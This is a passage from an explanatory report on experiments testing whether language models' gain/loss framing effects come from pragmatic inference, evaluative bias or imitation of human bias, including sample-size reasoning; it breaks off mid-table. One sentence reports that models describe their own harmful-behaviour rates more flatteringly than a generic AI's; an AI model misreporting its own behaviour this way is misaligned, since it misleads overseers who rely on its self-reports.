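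As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have tested whether the inferences models state from gain and loss frames predict their choices under those frames. Related experiments, described earlier, give reason to doubt that they do. Some models correctly identified the more reliable source but barely used that information, and others followed advice they rated as harmful. A model might therefore estimate very different averages for "made 40%" and "missed 60%" but be equally willing to sign the player under either description.

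An experimenter could first measure the gaps in beliefs and in choices across, say, 40 scenarios, and check whether scenarios with larger belief gaps also have larger choice gaps. A correlation would support the inference account, but strongly emotional wording could also produce one by increasing each gap independently.

### Transferring the belief to another conversation

The two-group design used by Müller-Trede and colleagues gives stronger evidence and is easy to run on a model. In one conversation, the model makes an estimate from a framed record. In a new conversation, the same model sees the complete, unframed record with that estimate and decides whether to sign the player. The experimenter should pass on only the numbers, with makes and misses both stated, because a written explanation could carry over the frame's tone, for example by calling the player "a shaky shooter".

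The experimenter should also transfer each estimate separately, not the average for each frame. Suppose a model signs a player who makes 40% of his shots only if it thinks a typical player makes a smaller share. After "made 40%", half of its estimates for the typical player are 30% and half are 44%. After "missed 60%", half are 36% and half are 50%. The averages are 37% and 43%, so transferring them would lead the model to sign the player only under the first wording. Transferring each estimate separately would lead it to sign him half the time under either wording.

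| What the experimenter passes on | Signings, estimates from "made 40%" | Signings, estimates from "missed 60%" | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The average estimate (37% / 43%) | 100% | 0% | 100 points |
| Each estimate separately | 50% | 50% | 0 |

The averages produce an enormous gap that the individual estimates don't support.

If the ordinary framing gap is 30 points and the transferred estimates produce a gap of 20, the inference could account for about two-thirds of the effect. The true share may be smaller, because a model may give more weight to an average printed in the prompt than to one it has inferred. A transferred gap near zero is easier to interpret. If stating a typical player's record outright barely changes the model's choices, an inference about that record is unlikely to explain its original choices, though the model could still be inferring something else, such as the writer's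 opinion of the player.

### Supplying the missing fact

The experimenter can also keep the frame and state the fact that the reader would otherwise have to infer. For example, if the prompt says how a typical player shoots, the model doesn't have to infer it from "missed 60%". The table gives invented signing rates for the two wordings, "made 40%" and "missed 60%".

| What the prompt says about a typical player | If an inference about the typical player causes the gap | If evaluative bias causes the gap |
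|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 65% / 35% | 65% / 35% |
| Makes 30%, misses 70% | 75% / 75% | 85% / 55% |
| Makes 50%, misses 50% | 25% / 25% | 45% / 15% |

In both cases, the model rates the player more highly when typical players are worse. An experiment can distinguish the explanations by testing whether the two wordings still lead to different choices when the model has the same average under both.

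However, the added fact may remove the gap for another reason. If it gives both the typical player's makes and his misses, it could draw the attention of someone reading "missed 60%" to the shots the player made, so the attention account also predicts a smaller gap. The experimenter can check this by stating the average in the same terms as the record, as in "He missed 60% of his shots, and a typical player misses 50%." This supplies the average but still mentions only misses, so any remaining gap could come from neglecting the shots he made but not from an inference about the average. A control sentence about a typical player's height would show whether adding any comparison has the same effect.

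A model, like the basketball experts, may already know the fact. The experimenter could compare players in the NBA with players in an invented sport, after checking in separate conversations how well the model knows each average. If inference about the average causes the gap, the frame should affect both estimates and choices less for the NBA players. As in the scout experiment, the players in both sports should be borderline cases. A question about a treatment for an invented disease, like the medical question in the human experiment, would show whether the model still responds to frames elsewhere.

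### What a reader might infer in the disease problem

The fact missing from the disease problem is less obvious. A reader might infer from "200 people will be saved" that the official favors the sure option, or that so many survivors would be unusual in such an outbreak. The experimenter should ask about both, since a model could make one inference without the other.

For the production test, the experimenter could tell the model that it is an official who prefers one of the programs, chosen at random, and ask it to choose between the complete gain version and the complete loss version. Each version needs to describe both programs because people who could word each program separately usually gave the gamble a mixed description. In that experiment, Sher and McKenzie also found that people who preferred the sure option were more likely to describe it as saving lives when their preference was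 stronger. Strength of preference made no such difference among people who preferred the gamble.

In a new conversation, the model would read one version and estimate the probability that the official prefers the sure option. In another conversation, the model would receive that estimate and a full description of both programs, then choose between them.

GPT-4o-mini, for example, has a 60-point gap between the two wordings. If its estimate of the official's preference were the same under both, an inferred recommendation would be an unlikely cause of the gap. If its estimates were 70% under one wording and 30% under the other, and supplying those estimates changed its choices by only 5 points, the model would be inferring a recommendation, but that would explain little of the gap.

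## Testing whether models copy human bias from training text

If no inference explains a model's framing effect, the model may be copying the human one. The imitation hypothesis combines three claims about how a model could come to copy people, and they need different tests.

The recall claim is that the model has learned one famous problem and its usual answers. It could pair "saved" with the sure option and "die" with the gamble without learning anything about other problems. The broader habit claim is that the model has learned how people tend to respond to positive and negative wording, and responds the same way to unpublished problems. The role-playing claim is that the model could choose in more than one way but answers as a human character would, perhaps because the prompt resembles a psychology experiment.

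A gap that comes from recall should disappear on unfamiliar problems, while one that comes from a copied habit should remain. A gap that comes from role-playing should change with the character the model plays.

### What "learned from text" leaves open

Evidence that a model learned its framing gap from human text would not show that it copied human bias, because models also learn pragmatic inference from human text. A model that had learned only how speakers talk could infer that beef described as "25% fat" is probably fattier than most, and rate it lower for that reason. A model that had learned only how shoppers react would also rate the beef lower, but without inferring how it compares with other beef.

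When told that a coin toss chose the label, a model that draws inferences from the wording should ignore it in its ratings, while a model that copies shoppers should ignore it only if shoppers do.

A close match with people's answers also doesn't show whether a model is copying people or understands politeness. In *CogGym*, Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers on a polite-speech task accounted for 95% of the variation in people's average answers, compared with 97% for a new group of 30 people. Scenarios from the same line of research ask, for example, what someone should tell a friend about a cake they didn't enjoy.

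### Unfamiliar problems

Recall is the easiest of the three claims to test, and existing results already limit how much of the framing effect it can explain. Only one of Chandramouli and Gernand's four scenarios is about a disease, and each scenario supplied a quarter of the runs under each wording. A model that responded to wording only in the outbreak scenario could therefore show an overall gap of at most 25 points. Without information cards, all six models had larger gaps. Llama 4 Maverick's was 79 points, so its gap across the storm, wildfire and reserve-fund scenarios must have averaged at least 72 points.

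A model can't produce that result just by remembering a single story. But the other scenarios keep the number 600 and the choice between a guaranteed third and an all-or-nothing gamble, so a model could still recognize the template.

An October 2026 experiment gives more direct evidence of recall. It tested Jev, the model whose probabilities moved with the frame even when its choices didn't. TypeSafe AI built Jev to make quick decisions inside other software. It picks from a list of options and gives a probability for each, but doesn't write text. In *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues gave Jev the original disease problem and an edited version. They used both wordings of each version, with the options in both orders, and ran each combination 250 times.

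The study reports Jev's probabilities partly as a confidence score. For two options, the score is 2p − 1, where p is the higher probability. The approximate probabilities below follow from those scores, and the ranges cover the two orders.

| Version | Probability of the gamble, gain wording | Probability of the gamble, loss wording | Average change | Chose the gamble, gain / loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
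| Original | About 5% | 38–42% | +34 points | 0% / 3% |
| Edited | 29–34% | 20–22% | −11 points | 0% / 0% |

Loss wording made Jev more likely to choose the gamble in the original problem, as it does with people, but less likely to choose it in the edited one. Recall of the original problem explains this difference better than a general habit copied from people or an evaluative bias against loss words, because either of those should have had the same effect in both problems.

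How much the new scenario improves the test depends on what the researchers edited, and the paper doesn't print the scenario. It says only that both versions offer a certain outcome and a gamble with the same expected value. If the edit changed what the loss wording implies as well as the story, the reversal could have nothing to do with memory.

A single edited scenario can also mislead, as another part of the same study shows. Jev had to say which was more probable: that a person has a certain occupation, or that the person has that occupation and also belongs to an activist group. The second can't be more probable than the first. Jev was right all 500 times on the famous version of this problem and wrong all 500 times on an edited one. On 30 more scenarios that the researchers wrote, Jev was always right on eleven, always wrong on nine, and wrong 54% of the time overall. It therefore doesn't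 seem to fail whenever it can't rely on memory, as the first two results alone suggested. Results on 30 new framing scenarios might be just as mixed.

Changing the numbers is another way to make a problem unfamiliar. Jones and Steinhardt did this with GPT-3 in their 2022 paper, *Capturing Failures of Large Language Models via Human Cognitive Biases*. They used eleven fractions for the share of people the sure option saves, including the original one third.

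| Share the sure option saves | GPT-3 gambled, gain / loss wording | Loss wording multiplied the odds of gambling by |
|---|---|---|
| Less than half | 11.3% / 60.0% | 11.8 |
| Half | 21.9% / 46.9% | 3.2 |
| More than half | 84.4% / 93.8% | 2.8 |

The odds avoid the ceiling problem described earlier, and they show that GPT-3 was less sensitive to the wording when the sure option saved at least half of the people.

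Jones and Steinhardt suggest that people might also gamble more when the chance of success is high, but prospect theory predicts that they would still prefer the sure option under gain wording. On the square-root curve from the earlier example, saving 400 people for certain scores 20, while a two-thirds chance of saving 600 scores 16.3. GPT-3 resembled people near the famous numbers and probably less so further away, as we would expect from a model that had learned the famous result better than the habit behind it. But the study had no human comparison, and GPT-3 may simply have taken the gamble whenever success looked likely.

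One result is evidence against recall. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* gave gpt-oss-120B the classic disease problem and an invented one about a logistics failure. When the prompt named the framing effect, the gap was 62 points on the classic problem and 79 on the invented one. If the model were repeating textbook percentages, the gap should have been larger on the classic problem. With only one scenario of each type, the difference between the two gaps may not mean much, but memory of the disease problem does not easily explain a 79-point gap on a story written for the experiment.

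For comparison, the same study has a result that recall would explain well. It adapted Asch's conformity experiment, in which people judge the lengths of lines after hearing several others give the same wrong answer. When the prompt named the experiment and told Llama 3.3 70B to be agreeable, the model went along with the wrong answer 46% of the time. It did so 4% of the time when the task was to match strings of invented symbols.

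Experimenters could also ask the model whether it recognizes a problem. *CogGym* did this for 175 experiments, asking models in separate requests to name the paper, its authors and its year, and to say how confident they were. A framing experiment could use the same questions to sort scenarios by whether the model recognizes them, then compare the framing gap in each group. If the gap is just as large in scenarios the model doesn't recognize, recall is an unlikely cause. A larger gap in recognized scenarios would be weaker evidence that recall is the cause, because those scenarios may share something else that widens the gap, such as talk of deaths.

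### Playing a participant

The gpt-oss-120B result fits role-playing better than recall or habit. The model had almost no framing gap in either scenario until the prompt said that this was a framing experiment. If the model had a habit of responding to wording, the gap should have appeared without that statement.

The model behaved similarly in the conformity experiment. It never followed the wrong majority when the prompt described an ordinary group task, but did so 83% of the time when the prompt named Asch's experiment. In the transcripts, it sometimes stated the correct answer before going along with the group, so it had judged the lines correctly and was giving the answer that participants in that experiment are known for.

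Character also made a difference. The table gives gpt-oss-120B's framing gap, in percentage points, when the prompt named the effect.

| Character in the prompt | Classic problem | Invented problem |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62 | 79 |
| Warm, cooperative, values group harmony | 56 | 54 |
| Skeptical, independent-minded, comfortable disagreeing | −32 | −46 |

The skeptical character did the opposite of what the named experiment is supposed to show. A copied habit or a stable evaluative bias would not reverse like that. But the character descriptions also acted as instructions, so a model told that it is comfortable disagreeing may have disagreed with the expected result.

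Naming the effect may likewise hint at the answer the experimenter wants. The study proposes a follow-up with a wrong label, such as telling the model that a framing problem comes from a study of anchoring, the pull of an irrelevant number on an estimate. If a framing gap appeared under both labels, the model would be responding to being in a psychology experiment. A gap that appeared only under the right label would probably mean the model was responding to the label's meaning.

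Without cards, Chandramouli and Gernand's models received only the scenario, with no label, and still had large gaps. They may have taken on the role of a participant because the scenario reads like a psychology experiment, but the results don't show that they did.

An experimenter can test for role-playing without naming any effect in the prompt, by asking the model to answer as a character who knows less than it does. People who know basketball well are less affected by whether shots are described as "made" or "missed". A model told to answer as someone who has never watched basketball still knows how well NBA players shoot. If its framing gap grows, it is choosing as that character would instead of using its own knowledge.

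A model that can play a character when asked may not do so by default. To test this, an experimenter could measure the model's framing gap in 40 scenarios with no character assigned, as "a typical survey participant", and as "an AI system making this decision itself". Role-playing would be a good explanation of the default gaps if they matched the survey participant's, scenario by scenario, and differed from the AI system's.

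### Copying choices described in the prompt

Experimenters can't easily see what a model learned in training, but they can put human choices into the prompt and see whether the model copies them. *Mimicry Without Understanding* (Yechiam and Tarabeih, 2026) tested this with GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B. The experimenters invented two currencies of equal value, Tenits and Tanas, and told the models which one people liked better, for example that people preferred 11 Tenits to 12 Tanas. The models then chose between a safe amount in one currency and a lottery that paid 10 Tenits or 10 Tanas with equal chance. They took the safe amount more often when it was in the currency people liked, though less so when that meant giving up half of the lottery's value.

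In the next study, the examples gave no evidence of a preference, because people chose 12 Tenits over 11 Tanas, as anyone who valued the two equally would. The models still favored Tenits. Yechiam and Tarabeih conclude that models copy human behavior even when that behavior is not evidence of what people like.

However, a pragmatic reader might have done the same. The prompt first said that people "tend to treat them differently" and then gave four examples, all of people choosing Tenits. A reader who assumes the examples illustrate that statement will conclude that people like Tenits more. The writer's decision to mention the numbers supports that conclusion, even though the numbers themselves don't. So an experiment meant to demonstrate copying may have detected an inference about the writer.

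Another of their studies examined loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains. Each model read the abstract of one of three papers, which had estimated that people weigh losses 1.96, 1.31 and 1.07 times as heavily as gains. The models then accepted or rejected a series of coin-toss bets, and they showed more loss aversion when the paper reported a higher estimate, even though the papers present loss aversion as a bias. By the same logic, a textbook that calls the framing effect an error could still teach a model to show it.

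But the prompt also included an instruction to answer using only the information provided. The only information was an abstract about people's choices, so copying those choices was close to following instructions. A better prompt would include the abstract as background, with no instruction to rely on it. Even then, the experiment would test the effect of text the model has just read, which may influence it more than the same text would as a tiny part of its training.

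### Changing the training

Training experiments address the source of the gap more directly. Developers usually first pretrain a model to predict the next word in an enormous body of text, then fine-tune it on a much smaller set of examples to teach it how to respond to instructions.

Early evidence seemed to show that fine-tuning caused the bias. *Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023) compared pretrained models with their fine-tuned versions. One test measured the certainty effect, the preference for a sure thing even when a gamble pays more on average. The score is the change in how often a model picks an option when that option becomes certain.

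| Family | Pretrained | Fine-tuned on instructions | Fine-tuned with human feedback as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Mistral | 0.03 | 0.29 | Not tested |
| T5 | 0.09 | 0.17 | Not tested |

The increase for T5 was not statistically significant. Fine-tuning also strengthened belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable, while results on a third bias were mixed. The researchers did not test framing. Their results could mean that fine-tuning introduces the bias, perhaps because the examples contain biased human answers, or that the bias comes from pretraining and fine-tuning only teaches the model to answer questions well enough for it to show.

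Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, separated these readings by swapping the fine-tuning data of two models. OLMo-7B is normally fine-tuned on Tulu-2, a collection of conversations, and T5-11B on Flan, a collection of language tasks. They fine-tuned each model on each collection three times, with different random seeds, and tested all twelve resulting models for 32 biases.

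Models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models fine-tuned on the same data, which suggests that fine-tuning data was not the main source of the biases. On a standard measure of how well a grouping fits, which runs from −1 to 1, grouping by pretraining scored 0.104 and grouping by fine-tuning data scored 0.028. Neither grouping fit well, but only the pretraining result was statistically significant. Grouping by pretraining also scored higher for versions of Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B that other developers had fine-tuned.

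The framing results on their own are more striking. Scores run from −1 to 1, and a positive score means a shift in the same direction as humans show. The scores come from ratings in workplace scenarios, so they aren't comparable with the percentage-point gaps elsewhere.

| Pretrained model | Fine-tuned on Tulu-2, mean (range over seeds) | Fine-tuned on Flan, mean (range over seeds) |
|---|---|---|
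| OLMo-7B | 0.52 (0.32 to 0.66) | 0.47 (0.36 to 0.58) |
| T5-11B | 0.13 (0.04 to 0.22) | 0.11 (−0.06 to 0.29) |

Changing the fine-tuning data made almost no difference to the average, while changing the pretrained model made a large one.

However, the paper also reports that Flan-T5, the version of T5 that its own developers fine-tuned on Flan, scored 0.44, about as high as the OLMo models. Itzhak and colleagues used only about 350,000 of Flan's 15 million examples and trained only a small set of added weights, so more thorough fine-tuning may give T5 a large framing effect. OLMo and T5 also differ in architecture, so the difference between the rows may not come from their training text.

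If the framing effect comes from pretraining, that fits imitation and learned pragmatics equally well. Pretraining text contains many examples of people reacting to positive and negative wording, and of speakers choosing words for a reason. A model could also acquire an evaluative bias from this text because "die" often appears in negative contexts. Swapping the fine-tuning data can't distinguish these explanations, since all three depend on pretraining. The swap does count against the explanation that a few hundred thousand example answers teach the model to be swayed by wording.

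### Removing the text

A stronger test would change the pretraining text, for example by using only text from before anyone had published a framing experiment. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, describe a 13-billion-parameter model trained on English text from before 1931, fifty years before the disease problem. They also trained a second model on modern web text, using the same architecture and amount of training computation. talkie-lm's *talkie 13b*, the page where the models are available, offers the second model for this kind of controlled comparison.

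As of December 2026, no published study appears to have tested gain and loss framing in a date-limited model. A cheap experiment would give talkie and its modern twin the disease problem and a set of unfamiliar problems with the same structure. If the modern twin's gap between the gain and loss versions were 40 points larger than talkie's on the disease problem but about the same as talkie's on the others, the extra 40 points would probably come from recall.

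Some later text got through the filter, and talkie can produce facts about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War, so the experimenter would need to check that it can't complete a description of the disease problem. The conversational version is also less purely historical than the pretrained one, because its developers used Claude models to grade its answers and to hold practice conversations with it. It would be better to compare the two pretrained models by the probability each gives to the two options as the next words.

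If talkie showed no gap, that might be because of its limited ability. It does worse than its twin on average, partly because of errors in the scanned text, though the two are similar on basic language and number tasks.

If talkie did show a gap, that would be evidence against recall but not against habit, because people in the 1920s presumably also reacted to wording and wrote down their reactions. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) warns against treating such a model as a person from the past, partly because historical records are a biased source on everyday speech. People use phrases like "half empty" and "missed 60%" in everyday speech, so a model trained on patents and law reports might have missed regularities that any speaker of the time knew.

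Filtering a modern collection of text would avoid the old scans. Developers could train one model with every passage that discusses framing experiments removed, and a second with an equal amount of unrelated text removed. Comparing the two would again test only whether models recall those experiments. Nobody could filter out every human reaction to wording without also removing most of the evidence about how speakers choose words.

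An experimenter who wants to separate a copied habit from learned pragmatics would have to write the training text. They could fine-tune a model on thousands of short stories about an invented cloth, whose threads are all either "brell" or the less durable "tosk". Merchants describe a roll as "70% brell" or "30% tosk", and buyers decide whether to pay the usual price. The stories would have four versions. In two of them, merchants tend to mention brell when a roll has more of it than most, and in the other two they choose the wording at random. Within each pair, buyers respond to the wording in one version and ignore it in the other.

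| Merchants' wording depends on quality | Buyers in the stories respond to wording | Prediction if the model copies buyers | Prediction if the model draws inferences from merchants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Gap | Gap |
| Yes | No | No gap | Gap |
| No | Yes | Gap | No gap |
| No | No | No gap | No gap |

The two middle rows can separate the explanations, but ordinary text can't because it resembles the top row. "Brell" would pick up good associations in all four versions, so an evaluative bias would add about the same amount to each gap and cancel out when the gaps are compared.

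In the third row, a model that reads about buyers responding to the wording might reasonably conclude that the wording is informative. The stories should therefore include how the rolls turned out and show that buyers who went by the wording did no better than those who ignored it.

### Copying people's failure to adjust

Most experimenters can't train a model, but they can look for cases where people respond differently from an ideal pragmatic reader. Randomly chosen wording seems to be such a case. An ideal reader who believes that a coin toss chose the wording should ignore it, but people told that a computer had chosen the wording at random showed no detectable reduction in the framing effect. A model that copies people should also keep responding to the wording when told it was chosen at random.

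A speaker with opposing interests doesn't provide this contrast, because people do discount the frame in that case, as an ideal reader should.

| Chooser | Framing gap when a coin toss chose the wording | Framing gap when the speaker gains by misleading |
|---|---|---|
| People, in experiments so far | No detectable reduction | Shrinks |
| Model that copies people's habits | No detectable reduction | Shrinks |
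| Ideal pragmatic reader | Disappears | Shrinks or disappears |
| Chooser with only an evaluative bias | Stays | Stays |

An experimenter who tested only an opposed speaker might see the gap shrink and conclude that the model reasons pragmatically, when it had only copied people who do. The opposed-speaker condition is still useful alongside the coin toss, because it distinguishes a model that copies people from one with a fixed evaluative bias.

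The coin toss is more informative when the model adjusts than when it doesn't. If a model's gap falls from 30 points to 3 while people's falls from 30 to 27, copying people's responses can't explain the model's larger adjustment. If the model's gap stays at 30, the model may be copying people, but it may also have an evaluative bias, disbelieve the statement about the coin toss, or understand the statement and fail to use it, as several models did with information about unreliable sources.

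This argument needs better human data than anyone has. The existing result comes from one scenario about a basketball player, and it doesn't rule out that people reduce their gap by 40%. If a model reduced its gap by 40%, that would look like partly rational inference if people don't adjust at all, but like copying if people reduce theirs by the same amount. Experimenters should give people and models the same text across many scenarios.

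An experiment with many scenarios can show in which ones a model adjusts, as well as how much it adjusts on average. People might adjust to a coin toss when the subject is medicine but not when it is sport, for reasons unrelated to what the wording reveals. If a model adjusted in the same scenarios as people, imitation would explain the match better than ideal reasoning.

A model might also adjust fully for a message's randomness, even though real participants don't, because it learned from passages in which people sensibly dismiss random messages. Its answers would then match an ideal reader's, but it would be copying an idealized description of how people behave.

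### Comparing choices with predictions about people

To address that possibility, the experimenter can ask the model what it expects people to do. In one conversation, the model reads a problem and chooses an option. In another, it reads the same problem and estimates how many of 100 people would take the sure option. If the experimenter adds a statement that a coin toss chose the wording, the second conversation must specify that the 100 people also read that statement. Otherwise, an accurate forecaster would predict an ordinary framing gap.

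Here are invented framing gaps, in percentage points, for two models.

| Measure | Official chose the wording | Coin toss chose the wording |
|---|---|---|
| Copier's own choices | 30 | 27 |
| Copier's prediction of people | 30 | 27 |
| Pragmatic reader's own choices | 30 | 2 |
| Pragmatic reader's prediction of people | 30 | 27 |

When an official chose the wording, the two models give the same results. Agreement between a model's choices and its predictions of people's choices does little to distinguish them, because the model may base those predictions on its own reaction, or the predictions may reflect an assumption that people draw the same sensible inference it does. When a coin toss chose the wording, choices and predictions differ only in the pragmatic reader.

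The comparison fails if the model wrongly predicts that people will ignore a randomly chosen wording, because both models would then have gaps near zero in the second column. The experimenter should therefore concentrate on scenarios where the model predicts that people will still be influenced by the random wording. Human data on the same problems, like the matched experiment in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, would show whether those predictions are right, but this comparison depends on what the model predicts, even if it is wrong.

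The two questions should differ as little as possible. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) offers a way to do this. Its scenarios about tactful speech differ only in grammatical person, so the question is what a named speaker should say, what "I" should say, or what the model itself would say. A framing experiment could likewise change only the last line of the problem. Adding background about the people seems unnecessary. In *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (2026), including a person's earlier dialogue had little or no effect on how accurately a model predicted their choices in risky-choice and attribute framing problems.

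The experimenter should also have the model choose rather than ask what it would choose. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found that models' descriptions of their own behavior are largely generic. On six tests of harmful behavior, models predicted lower rates for themselves than for an unspecified AI agent, and the predictions about the unspecified agent were at least as accurate. A model's description of how it would respond to a frame might therefore be a flattering version of how it thinks any model would respond.

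A model that copies human choices can show a larger or smaller framing gap than the one it predicts for people. For example, a model might predict that 72% of people take the sure option under gain wording and 22% under loss wording, as in the original experiment. If it chooses at those rates, its own gap is 50 points. If it always chooses the option it predicts most people will take, it takes the sure option every time under gain wording and never under loss wording, so its gap is 100 points. With predictions of 65% and 55%, the same rule produces no gap, because the sure option is the majority choice under both wordings. A gap larger than the human one is therefore not evidence against copying, and neither is the absence of a gap where the human one is small. The experimenter can check for this rule by plotting the model's choices against its predictions across scenarios. A model that copies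 the majority should switch abruptly from one option to the other where its prediction crosses 50%, under either wording.

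## A combined experiment, worked through

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published an experiment that combines these manipulations in a language model, so the scenario and results below are invented for illustration. The experiment crosses two frames (gain and loss), two ways of giving the number (bare and "exactly") and three sources of the wording (a helpful speaker, a coin toss and an opposed speaker), which makes twelve versions of one problem.

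Testing each manipulation separately would take less work but could give the wrong answer. The two options have the same average outcome, so even a slight reason to prefer one may settle the choice. A model might have two such reasons, an "at least" reading of the number and a recommendation it infers from the frame, and either might be enough on its own. Suppose the framing gap is 30 points in the ordinary version, 28 with "exactly" and 28 with a coin toss, but 2 with both. Someone who ran two separate experiments would find almost no reduction in either and wrongly conclude that pragmatic inference plays no part.

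### The prompts

This version has gain wording, a bare number and a helpful speaker:

> You manage a sound archive. A burst pipe threatens 450 tapes, and you must choose one of two rescue plans. Dana has surveyed the building and knows which plan suits it better. Dana earns a bonus if you choose that plan. Two wordings of the memo below were available. An auditor confirmed that both are true and that all counts are in digits. Dana chose the wording, and a coin toss chose the color of the folder.
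>
> Plan A: 150 tapes will be saved.
>
> Plan B: There is a 1-in-3 chance that all 450 tapes will be saved and a 2-in-3 chance that none will be saved.
>
> Which plan do you choose? Answer with A or B only.

This one has loss wording, "exactly" and a coin toss:

> You manage a sound archive. A burst pipe threatens 450 tapes, and you must choose one of two rescue plans. Dana has surveyed the building and knows which plan suits it better. Dana earns a bonus if you choose that plan. Two wordings of the memo below were available. An auditor confirmed that both are true and that all counts are exact. A coin toss chose the wording, and Dana chose the color of the folder.
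>
> Plan A: Exactly 300 tapes will be lost.
>
> Plan B: There is a 1-in-3 chance that no tapes will be lost and a 2-in-3 chance that all 450 will be lost.
>
> Which plan do you choose? Answer with A or B only.

For the opposed speaker, the experimenter changes "if you choose that plan" in the helpful version to "if you choose the other plan". The remaining versions recombine the same pieces.

The scenario includes Dana's survey because the plans are equal on average. Unless Dana knows something that favors one plan, an opposed speaker has nothing to mislead the reader about.

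Every version mentions a coin toss, a folder and a bonus, so mentioning them can't explain a difference between versions. Meaningless filler would be a worse control because it can itself affect responses. In *Measuring Pragmatic Influence in LLM Instructions*, Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026) gave five models pairs of conflicting tasks and put a short phrase, such as a claim to be the system administrator, before the second task. As a control, they put nonsense text of similar length in the same place. The nonsense also changed the models' responses, and the Qwen models sometimes copied it into their answers as a heading.

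The sentences about Dana make the model more likely to reason about the speaker, which an ordinary framing problem doesn't do. The experimenter should therefore also run both frames without mentioning Dana, the auditor or the coin. If the gap between the frames is very different in those runs, the results from the twelve versions may not explain it.

### Three possible results

The table gives invented percentages choosing the sure plan under gain and loss wording, with the framing gap in parentheses.

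| Number | Source of the wording | Disappearing gap | Constant gap | Partial gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare | Helpful speaker | 65 / 35 (30) | 65 / 35 (30) | 65 / 35 (30) |
| Bare | Coin toss | 51 / 49 (2) | 64 / 36 (28) | 60 / 40 (20) |
| Bare | Opposed speaker | 50 / 50 (0) | 65 / 36 (29) | 58 / 42 (16) |
| "Exactly" | Helpful speaker | 64 / 35 (29) | 65 / 36 (29) | 62 / 38 (24) |
| "Exactly" | Coin toss | 50 / 49 (1) | 64 / 35 (29) | 57 / 43 (14) |
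| "Exactly" | Opposed speaker | 50 / 51 (−1) | 64 / 36 (28) | 55 / 45 (10) |

The next table shows how far each change reduces the gap from its starting value of 30 points.

| Change | Disappearing gap | Constant gap | Partial gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add "exactly" | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Let a coin toss choose the wording | 28 | 2 | 10 |
| Make the speaker an opponent | 30 | 1 | 14 |
| Add "exactly" and a coin toss | 29 | 1 | 16 |

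The gap disappears when the wording is random, which suggests that the model was drawing an inference from the speaker's choice of frame. Evaluative bias alone can't explain the disappearance, and neither can lower-bound readings, because adding "exactly" makes almost no difference. Finding out what the model inferred would take separate questions about its beliefs. The model could also be imitating descriptions of sensible readers. It is probably not imitating the people tested so far, since they showed no detectable adjustment to random wording.

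The constant gap favors evaluative bias, but other explanations remain possible. The model may have incomplete preferences, be copying people, or be drawing an inference it can't suppress. It may also understand the sentence about the coin but fail to use it, as some models did with information about unreliable sources. An experimenter who stopped here could conclude that the manipulations failed to reduce the gap, but not that the model is biased.

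In the partial gap, adding "exactly" removes 6 points whether or not a coin toss chose the wording, and the coin toss removes 10 points with or without "exactly". This suggests that lower-bound readings and inferences about the speaker both contribute to the gap. With both changes, 14 points remain.

Those 14 points could come from evaluative bias, or from the model treating the coin-toss statement as possibly false. With "exactly" and a helpful speaker, the gap is 24 points. If all 24 came from inference about the speaker, and the model gave the coin-toss statement only a 42% chance of being true, the statement would reduce the gap by about 10 points, leaving 14.

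The opposed speaker also reduces the framing effect by 4 points more than the coin toss does. A skilled opponent's wording is no less informative than wording chosen by a coin toss, so the extra reduction may come from distrust of the whole memo. Versions that state both halves of each outcome, like the scouts' unframed reports in the basketball example, could test this explanation.

### How many responses it takes

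Suppose the experimenter wants to detect a fall in the gap from 30 points to 15, with 80% power (an 80% chance of finding the fall if it is real) at the 5% significance level. The comparison involves four versions, because each gap needs a gain and a loss version. The number of independent responses needed per version is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) + p₃(1 − p₃) + p₄(1 − p₄)] / 0.15²

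The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the significance level and the power. Each p is the rate of choosing the sure plan in one version. Each p(1 − p) is at most 0.25, so the bracket is at most 1 and n is at most 7.84 / 0.0225, or about 350. Twelve versions therefore need at most about 4,200 responses.

Smaller effects require many more responses. Detecting the 6-point effect of "exactly" in the partial gap would take about 2,200 responses per version with the helpful speaker alone, but averaging over the experiment's three sources cuts this to about 730. Testing whether "exactly" changes the effect of the coin toss is harder because it requires comparing eight versions. Detecting a 15-point change in that effect takes about 700 responses per version.

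With so many possible comparisons, some will look significant by chance. The experimenter should name the main comparison in advance, such as the effect of the coin toss averaged over both number wordings, and treat the rest as secondary.

### Why one scenario isn't enough

A model can answer the archive problem 350 times in an afternoon. This gives a good estimate of its gap on that problem but little information about other problems. Lin (2025), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, warns against treating repeated responses from one model as if they came from separate participants. The sample size should instead depend on the number of independent units, which are scenarios if the claim is about framing in general.

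Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured how the number of question templates affects the reliability of scores on a mathematics benchmark with many variants of each template. Across repeated draws of 100 problems, the score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates, and 9.2 points when they came from ten templates with ten variants each. With ten templates, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score only 51% of the time.

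The reason is that variants of a template tend to succeed or fail together. If each source supplies m observations, and two observations from the same source have a correlation of ρ, the variance grows by a factor called the design effect:

1 + (m − 1)ρ

In Qiu's pilot data ρ was 0.74, so with ten variants per template the design effect is about 7.7, and 100 problems are worth about 13 independent ones. This formula somewhat understated the increase that Qiu measured. Even a weak correlation can greatly reduce the effective sample size when there are many repeats. *AMEL* (2026), a study of how earlier messages affect models' judgments, had 8,387 observations on 63 items. The correlation within items was only 0.066, but the observations were worth only about 870 independent ones.

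For the framing experiment, suppose the coin toss reduces the gap by 15 points on average, but the true reduction varies between scenarios with a standard deviation of 12 points. The standard error of the estimated average is then about

√(0.12² / K + 1 / n)

where K is the number of scenarios and n is the total number of responses per version. For 80% power, it must be no more than about 5.4 points.

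| Scenarios | Responses per version in each scenario | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
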